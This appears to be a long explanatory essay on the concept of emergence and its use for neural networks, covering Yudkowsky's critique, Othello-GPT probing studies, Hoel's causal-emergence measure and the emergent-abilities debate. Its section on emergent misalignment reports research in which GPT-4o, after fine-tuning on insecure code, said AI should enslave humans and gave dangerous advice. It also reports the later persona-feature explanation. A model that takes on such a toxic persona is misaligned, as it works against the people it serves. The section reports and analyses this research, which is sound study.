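Other philosophers doubt that the need for simulation is enough for emergence. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, also requires that the high-level states have a shorter description than a full list of their details. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system without computational shortcuts may still be predictable and need not be emergent.

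A behaviour that nobody programmed can also be one that the designer intended. In notes from 1990 that he attached to the 2002 paper, Chalmers considers defining emergence as the appearance of interesting properties outside the designer's goals. One example is an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. When a network is trained to recognise cats, no programmer writes a rule for recognising them, so the ability is emergent in CSET's sense. It is not emergent by the definition Chalmers considers, because recognising cats was the designer's goal.

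### Yudkowsky's objection

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, objects to using the noun as an explanation. The argument has four steps:

1. The verb is harmless when a specific model follows it. Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics, and the reader can judge that theory on its merits. "Arises from" would do just as well, and nobody would accept "arisence" as an explanation of gravity.
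2. Without such a model, the usual definition says only that high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. This fits everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent is therefore like pointing out that it isn't a quark.
3. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no prediction about minds that they could not make before.
4. The word nevertheless feels like an answer, so people may stop looking for one. Curiosity "feels sated, but it has not been fed."

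Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to test whether the sentence still means the same thing. For example, "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and someone who believes the first sentence would make the same predictions as someone who believes the second.

Recent writing about neural networks gives mixed results on this test. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes a network's ability to recognise cats as "an emergent system property of the whole". Without "emergent", the phrase still places the ability in the whole network. The paper also says that "emergent abilities arise from the complex dynamics of highly sensitive nonlinear systems". Deleting "emergent" again changes little and leaves a very broad claim about causes. Havlík supports this claim with evidence that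 changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can affect a network as much as replacing all the starting weights. This may explain why two training runs end differently, but it doesn't explain how either network learned to add.

Deleting "emergent" changes the meaning more in a sentence that CSET quotes from a 2022 paper on language models: "emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". Without that word, the sentence would mean that no ability can be predicted this way, which is false because models improve smoothly at many tasks. The word matters because the paper defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This definition doesn't establish that such abilities appear suddenly, but it lets researchers check.

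### Does the word rule anything out?

Defenders of the word "emergent" usually answer Yudkowsky by defining it. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, posted on the online forum LessWrong by the user DragonGod, defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and none of its parts has to any degree. On this definition, to call consciousness emergent is to predict that no single neuron is even slightly conscious. DragonGod compares the word to "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Knowing that a sorting method is recursive rules out many other methods, though it isn't enough to write the program.

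The definition does exclude some properties of neural networks. In the XOR network, AND is not emergent relative to the hidden units because h2 computes it alone, whereas XOR is emergent because no single unit of this kind can compute it. A network's storage size is not emergent either, because it is the sum of the sizes of its parts. Finding a single unit that produced all of a language model's grammar would disprove the claim that the grammar is emergent.

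But the definition is so broad that, as Chalmers notes, it also covers filing cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates. A commenter called gjm adds that a human brain's weight of more than a kilogram would count as emergent, since no single neuron weighs that much. Defenders can exclude such cases by requiring a property "of a different kind", but that phrase is about as vague as "emergent". Calling a behaviour emergent in this sense also doesn't identify its mechanism. XOR is emergent in both the original network and the alternative that adds ReLU(x − y) to ReLU(y − x), but only the original computes it as "OR minus AND".

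Another defence is that "emergent" means no designer put the property there. This is informative in biology, where it contradicts the claim that life or intelligence needs a designer. It also distinguishes a language model from a program whose author wrote a rule for every case. But it excludes almost nothing within a trained network, because nobody wrote the weights by hand. Chalmers's version is more selective because it depends on what the developers were aiming for, which anyone with access to the training data and objective can investigate. It still concerns only where an ability came from, and two networks could acquire the same ability by accident but carry it out in completely different ways.

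Bedau offers a more demanding standard. In the Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that produces gliders at regular intervals. An irregular heap of cells might also send out six evenly spaced gliders by chance. In both cases, a full history of the cells explains the gliders. But only the gun's gliders also have a simpler explanation, which is that any gun of that type would have produced the same stream, even if many of the cells had been different. Similarly, once a transit strike has put too many cars on the road, a traffic jam will make people late whichever cars are in it.

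If "emergent" means that an explanation like the one for the glider gun exists, then calling a behaviour emergent is a claim that could be false. It implies that the behaviour would stay the same under many changes to the details, and that someone who knew a few high-level facts could predict it. The accidental stream shows that a system can fail this standard, and measuring how well a system meets it requires quantitative criteria. But calling a behaviour emergent only asserts that an explanation exists. The gun or the density of traffic provides the explanation itself, and Yudkowsky has no objection to "emerges from" when a model of that kind follows.

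People can also easily show that a behaviour is emergent in one sense and then draw conclusions that depend on another. In *Emergence*, a long review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines it as the whole having a property that its parts lack. McKenzie adds that people also associate emergence with unpredictability, irreducibility and sudden change, but that nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient for it. So if an ability is emergent in McKenzie's sense, it doesn't follow that it will appear suddenly or resist explanation.

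Havlík's paper seems to leap from the fact that individual units lack the abilities of the whole network to the conclusion that explaining emergence through mechanisms is "not a satisfactory goal". Its reason is that nobody can deduce from a detailed description of each unit's activity how a network generalises. That may be right for large networks, but researchers explained the induction circuit by identifying two attention heads and the information that passes between them, not by listing units. They also correctly predicted that one-layer models would lack the circuit's effect.

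### Was the target too easy?

Some readers complain that Yudkowsky attacked a careless use of the word and ignored the serious ones. A commenter on a later LessWrong post that defends the concept points out that Yudkowsky's essay on emergence quotes none of its leading defenders, although his criticism of vitalism, the old belief in a special life force, used Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the time, as its example.

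The complaint is fair to Anderson and Bedau, who had both published by then. Anderson never treats "more is different" as an explanation of superconductivity, which needed a theory of its own. Bedau agrees with part of the complaint, since he describes weak emergence as "the rule rather than the exception" and says that most cases are not interesting.

But some people did use the word carelessly. Another commenter searched for "the power of emergence" and found, on the first page of results, an interview in which Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on the subject, calls emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". Johnson probably meant this figuratively, and a web search can turn up poor arguments for almost anything. The history of philosophy has a more respectable example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Samuel Alexander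 held in 1920 that life is a new quality which emerges from chemistry and "admits no explanation". Alexander did not present the word as an explanation, but his view implies that people should stop looking for one.

Readers also debated in the comments whether the word fits everything. One proposed superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity was an example too. Another reader objected that the parts of a non-superconducting material don't superconduct either, so the whole has nothing new. The objection is correct if emergence means a property that no part has, but it doesn't help people who use the word without saying which definition they mean. In 2009 Yudkowsky observed that defenders kept insisting the word had a useful meaning, but gave a different one every time.

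### Emergent misalignment

Researchers named one behaviour of language models "emergent misalignment" before anyone had found its mechanism, so we can compare what the name contributed with what the later explanation added.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests or values. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the higher figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

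Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. The model fine-tuned on insecure code without that explanation still refused many harmful requests that a model fine-tuned to obey them would accept, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

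In the name "emergent misalignment", "emergent" indicates that the behaviour was unexpected and that the fine-tuning examples did not contain it. This is useful because it rules out the possibility that the model was repeating hostile answers from those examples. But "broad misalignment after narrow training" conveys the same information more precisely. Knowing that the misalignment was emergent would not have helped anyone predict that the classroom version would be harmless or that bad medical advice would have a similar effect to bad code, or work out how to reverse the damage. Betley and colleagues did not suggest that it would, and left a full explanation to later work.

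A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI published much of that explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. Several features that had become more active represented personas, or types of character. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Activating it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Its activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned, including models trained on bad advice about subjects other than code. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples made a misaligned model behave well again.

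This account has parts that researchers can change, which Yudkowsky found missing from the word "emergent" alone. The original model already has a feature for a certain kind of character. Training on insecure code strengthens that feature, and because it affects answers on many subjects, the bad behaviour spreads far beyond code. The explanation also resembles Bedau's glider gun example, since different training examples can strengthen the same feature and lead to similar behaviour. The interventions show that the feature has a causal role, though there may be other correct ways to divide up the model's activity, because the list of features depends on the autoencoder's settings.

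The persona feature does not explain why the model did not learn something narrower, such as writing bad code and nothing else. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this question in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but only by penalising it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, it became generally misaligned. They found that the general solution fitted the training examples more efficiently and was more stable when they disturbed the weights.

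The name did help other researchers recognise the same effect in models trained on different data and look for a common cause. A plainer name would have done this just as well, without suggesting that the cause lay in the complexity of the whole network. A few features turned out to account for much of the behaviour.

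## What evidence would show that a new level of organisation has emerged?

The persona feature helped to explain emergent misalignment because it was a single variable that summarised the activity of many units, and changing it changed the model's answers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a claim of emergence must identify coarse-grained variables like this one, a few summary quantities that replace many detailed ones, and show that they predict what the system will do. It criticises papers on language models for calling abilities emergent because they surprised someone, appeared suddenly in larger models or were not an explicit aim of training, since none of these reveals how a network is organised.

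### Screening off the details

The summary also has to screen off the details. This means that once someone knows the summary, knowing the details as well does not improve the prediction:

P(future | summary, details) = P(future | summary)

Engineers can use bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water will flow, without tracking any molecules. In the XOR network, the number of ones screens off which input was the 1. Once we know the number, knowing which input it was doesn't help us predict the output, because the output is the same either way. Screening off can be a matter of degree, and real cases are often less exact than this one. For example, Krakauer and colleagues accept economic theories based on interest rates and unemployment as useful but imperfect.

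They list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new state calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system itself uses a compressed representation, which makes it more accurate or efficient.
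4. **Novel bases:** the system develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalisation:** abilities that the system acquired on one task help it with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues don't say how many of the listed conditions are enough, so two people could use the list and disagree about a borderline case. But they require, at minimum, coarse-grained variables that predict behaviour, and would not accept a claim of emergence without them, however impressive the behaviour was.

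### Can training produce emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce a complicated whole. For example, a quartz crystal generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody arranged its atoms for that purpose. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from a rich environment by learning or evolving, as brains, economies and language models do.

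Claims of emergence in knowledge-in systems need more evidence because training adjusts every part individually. A network could in principle copy the regularities of its training data one by one, without forming any summary. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a new level exists, and researchers have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues go further, saying they would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it.

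Taken literally, this would exclude some of their own examples. Their table of knowledge-in emergence includes flocking birds, the visual system's receptive fields and a type of memory network that corrects errors in stored patterns. Evolution or learning shaped all of these. If natural selection favoured birds that avoid obstacles together, it "programmed" flocking about as much as training programs grammar into a language model. Even so, flocking has a simple description at the level of the group.

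The remark makes more sense as a warning about the behaviour that training rewards. A network trained to predict words will get better at predicting words, and nobody needs a new concept to describe that. But the training objective does not specify how the network should do it. The network might store a huge table of cases or build a compact model of whatever produced the data, so its method can be both a result of training and emergent.

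### A board the network never saw

A network that plays the board game Othello is a good test case, because researchers found something inside it that its training didn't directly reward. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

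In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the network received no description of the board or the rules. One version was trained on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a computer had chosen legal moves at random. The top prediction of the version trained on synthetic games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

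The synthetic version had not simply memorised its games. Li and colleagues trained a new network after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

However, legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model represents the board internally. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

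Li and colleagues therefore looked for the board with probes, which are separate classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer of the network. A probe with its own hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer.

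*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a probe this powerful might be computing the board instead of reading it from the network. The same kind of probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares in an untrained network, so training had clearly made the board easier to read, but this does not prove that the network had fully computed it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the earlier probes had tested for the wrong property. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white.

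| What the probe had to read | Type of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The linear probe for colour failed because colour depends on an exclusive or, which, as the XOR network shows, no single linear step can compute. A disc is black when exactly one of two statements is true: "this disc is mine" and "it is white's turn". A linear probe can find the empty squares but does no better than chance on the colours of the rest. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so 100% accuracy on those and 50% on the others would give about 76.5% overall, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

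### Changing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that the probe decodes. They altered the network's activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers calculated the new activations instead of copying them from another game.

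Before the edit, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network could not have been recalling similar positions from training.

Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's running state to scratch paper, on which several layers write the board while others are already using it. Controlling the board can require changes in several layers, even if one is enough to read it. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, and reduced errors to 0.10.

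Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the board causes the network's legal moves. These edits make that hard to accept, though successful edits can mislead, as the carry-one case in Llama showed. Nanda and colleagues give a better reason for caution. They found that from about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. It may be using a shortcut, since late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. The board still affects the network's moves at that stage, since editing it reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

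Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found that they also learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Does the board screen off the moves?

An Othello board summarises the moves that led to it because many different sequences of moves produce the same board. The summary isn't a shorter list, since the board has 64 squares and a game has at most 60 moves. If a network's predictions depend on the moves only through the board, they should be the same after any two openings that reach the same position.

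Vafa and colleagues tested whether two versions of Othello-GPT treat different openings the same way when they lead to the same board. The version trained on synthetic games did well, but the version trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings differently. When the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the synthetic version continued to play almost perfectly, while the championship version failed immediately.

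Strong players choose moves for strategic reasons, so an opening may contain clues about a player's next move that the board does not. This partly explains the championship version's first failure, but not its illegal moves after a small change. A non-linear probe could still read about 90% of the squares from this network, so a readable board does not guarantee that the board screens off the history.

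The same test exposed problems in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One network found the shortest route 97% of the time but often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

### A board built from many small rules

Even where the board does screen off the moves, the network may work out the board using a large collection of local rules instead of one general procedure. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a unit that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to particular squares, so the network needs other rules for the rest of the board. The earlier researchers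 suggested that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics" of this kind.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by trying to predict each unit's activity with a decision tree, using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board per prediction. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. Many of these units detect one of the patterns that make a particular move legal.

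To check that these units matter, the researchers switched off those that detect one such pattern. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern. This happened in only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules that the trees describe therefore partly determine the network's predictions, but in most positions the move kept much more of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

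Krakauer and colleagues take the bag of heuristics as a sign that the internal model may be less compressed than it first appeared. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the network learned a short algorithm, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the board is a real variable in the network. Screening off depends on what follows from the board, and the board can summarise the moves whether the network computes it with one rule or a thousand.

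The rules may help explain why the summary is imperfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is a stricter measure than the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction.

Othello networks do worst on the generalisation condition. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. They had apparently kept a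 coarser summary than the full board, which is enough to choose a legal move but not to work out which moves will be legal later.

On the evidence so far, the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games meets the minimum requirement for emergence for predicting moves. It has a compressed representation of the game's history, and it represents squares as "mine" or "yours", which researchers did not expect. It handles impossible boards and unusual moves, but its representation of the board seems to help little on new tasks. This case for emergence does not depend on scaling or on any sudden change.

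### Measuring causal emergence

Screening off can show that a summary loses nothing important. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a summary can also gain something, because causes and effects may be more tightly linked at a coarser level. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this with effective information. A researcher puts a system into each of its n states equally often and records what state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state provides, on average, about which state the researcher chose:

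EI = average over states s of Σ p(e | s) · log₂[p(e | s) / p(e)]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that state s leads to state e, the sum runs over all next states, and p(e) is the average of p(e | s) over all starting states. If grouping the states raises EI, Hoel calls the increase causal emergence.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. It never leaves D.

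1. If a researcher starts the system in each state equally often, every next state has an average probability of 1/4. For A, this is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, and for D it is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4.
2. Starting from A, B or C contributes log₂[(1/3)/(1/4)] = log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.
3. Starting from D contributes log₂[1/(1/4)] = 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

If A, B and C are grouped into one state, M, then M always leads to M and D always leads to D. If the researcher starts the system in M and D equally often, each next state has an average probability of 1/2. Each starting state contributes log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit, so EI, the average of these contributions, is 1 bit. This is about 0.19 bits higher than before grouping.

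The coarse description leaves out which of the three states the system is in, but this detail doesn't help predict the next state. Grouping can also raise EI in a system with no randomness, such as Hoel's network of six AND gates, where EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits. The detailed description of that network has lower EI because many different states lead to the same one.

### Where the extra information comes from

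The gain depends on a change in how often the researcher chooses each state. In the detailed description, D gets a quarter of the interventions. After the grouping, it gets half. If M kept the combined weight of its three members, it would get 3/4 of the interventions and D would get 1/4. The effective information would then be

3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂(4) ≈ 0.81 bits,

the same as before the grouping. The reverse also works. If the researcher chose D half the time and A, B and C one sixth of the time each, the detailed description would have 1 bit as well. With the same weights at both levels, grouping can never add information, because the groups are fixed by the states they contain.

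Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of equal weights but still recommends them at every level. Someone who wants to know how a light switch affects a bulb should try "on" and "off" equally often, without counting the atoms involved. This is sensible advice for designing an experiment, but it means that the original measure compares the results of two different experiments. In the four-state case, the difference between those experiments accounts for the whole gain.

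Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, had offered another defence. They examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found cases of causal emergence with all of them, so the effect is not peculiar to effective information. The agreement is weaker as independent confirmation, because they also proved that the measures are built from the same few components.

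Hoel's revised theory scores a system by its determinism minus its degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high when many states have the same effect. This score equals EI divided by log₂ n, the largest value EI could have with n states. The revised theory also measures the gain from each step along a path of successive groupings, whereas the original was used to find a single best level.

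| Description of the four-state system | States | EI (bits) | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| A and B grouped | 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| A, B and C grouped | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hoel says that the revised score can find causal emergence even when both levels use the same weights, and it does so here. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the two-group description scores 0.81, still about twice the detailed description's 0.41. But both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits, and the score doubles because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. The higher score therefore shows that the coarse description makes fuller use of its smaller set of states. This is a weaker claim than saying that the coarse level contains causal information missing from the detailed one.

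Another criticism is that the original theory picked whichever grouping had the most effective information, even if the result misrepresented the detailed system (*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, 2026). Later versions also require the groups to predict the detailed states to a set accuracy. Hoel's 2025 theory discards groupings whose behaviour does not match the underlying system, but Hoel denies that a match is enough for emergence, since a summary can be accurate without making any causal contribution of its own. Krakauer and colleagues require less here, because they count a compressed description that remains predictive as the basic sign of emergence.

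### Measures of emergence in trained networks

Effective information is hard to apply to a neural network because there are too many ways to group the network's states. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975, and a layer of just ten on-off units has 1,024 states. Recent studies of trained networks have therefore used measures that don't require a search through every grouping.

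*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tracks one of these, called Ψ, during training. It takes the information that a summary variable carries about its own next state and subtracts the information that each unit carries about that state:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yₜⁱ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the summary variable, Yⁱ is the activity of unit i, and I is the information that one quantity carries about another. A positive Ψ means that the summary predicts its own future better than the units do when their separate contributions are added up. A negative Ψ is inconclusive. If ten units all carry the same bit, the formula subtracts that bit ten times, so large networks can have a negative Ψ even if the summary is useful. The study therefore compares Ψ over the course of training instead of relying on its sign.

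Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, applied a related measure to networks that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. In successful networks, causal emergence early in training consistently predicted the final reward. In most tasks, changes in the networks' internal representations also followed improvements in reward. These findings are correlations, and Pigozzi and Levin suggest that later work could use interventions to establish causes.

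Hoel objects to measures of this kind because they depend on how much a system happens to vary during observation. In a ring of gates that each copy the previous one, every gate fully determines the next, but the measured information is low if the starting state rarely changes. A rising Ψ also suggests only that some summary is becoming more predictive, and does not show what the summary represents. In the Othello experiments, Nanda and colleagues could name their variables, change one square and predict which moves would become legal.

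### Capability and intelligence

In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues concluded that language models had at best emergent capabilities. They considered it unproven that the models had emergent intelligence, which uses a few compact concepts to solve a broad range of problems. They compared the models to calculators, which outperform people at arithmetic without being intelligent.

In their view, a calculator is not intelligent because it cannot draw analogies between its methods or adapt them to new purposes. They saw little reason to expect more of language models, which developers had trained to do well on benchmarks. They were judging models from 2025 and earlier.

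Krakauer and colleagues also require intelligence to be economical, since brute force can solve the same problems as an elegant method. By this standard, even outstanding results from newer models would not settle whether they are intelligent, because a few compact concepts or a very large collection of narrow ones could produce the same results. Researchers would have to look for the compact concepts inside the models, as they did for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT.

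## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Many papers on language models use a less demanding definition of emergence than Krakauer and colleagues do. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues that CSET quotes. On a graph of performance against model size, the curve for such an ability stays close to the level of guessing and then rises well above it.

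### The original examples

These rises attracted attention because a language model's overall performance improves smoothly. Researchers measure that performance by the loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that comes next. As developers increase a model's size, training text and computing power, the average loss falls along a regular curve called a scaling law.

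Individual tasks can follow a very different curve. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give these figures for GPT-3 models adding three-digit numbers:

| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 billion | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance on one task to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting it for a whole season. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so its accuracy on them can change quickly with little effect on the average loss.

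Such a rise can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, did better than guessing once it had 540 billion parameters.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 100% on the simple addition problems. The figures for GPT-3 therefore describe one family of models and don't set a minimum size for arithmetic.

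### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Whole answer right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
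|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

When p, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of fully correct five-token answers rises by 14 percentage points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the share rises by another 42 points. The average number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, so a researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress.

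The general version of the argument starts from a scaling law. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

accuracy ≈ p^L

for an answer of L tokens. Both formulas are smooth, but accuracy can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply. The approximation treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. In addition, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits.

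Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with p = 0.25 gets about 0.1% of five-token answers fully right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero about 90% of the time, so a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked these predictions on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same answers by counting the tokens that needed to be added, deleted or changed to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. On a larger set of questions, even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

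The researchers could not query most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so they examined published BIG-Bench results. If the jumps reflected changes in the models, they should have appeared under most reasonable scoring methods. But more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two methods. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps in multiple-choice scores disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

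They also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly.

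These results show that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but not that every jump comes from the scoring. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, saying that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that nothing in it rules out real ones.

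The all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters to users, because an accountant can't use a five-digit sum with one wrong digit. The same formula suggests why long sums remained difficult for much better models. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time would get 82% of 20-digit answers right, but only 37% of 100-digit answers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked consumer models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and reply with only the answer. Most made errors at 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided a large drop in accuracy as the numbers got longer.

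### Jumps under continuous measures

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored no better than chance. But they called all-or-nothing marking an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long series of tokens right.

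Some tasks are also impossible for a network below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage view. The induction circuit similarly needs two attention heads in different layers. These examples show that size can impose a real threshold, but not that such a threshold caused the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

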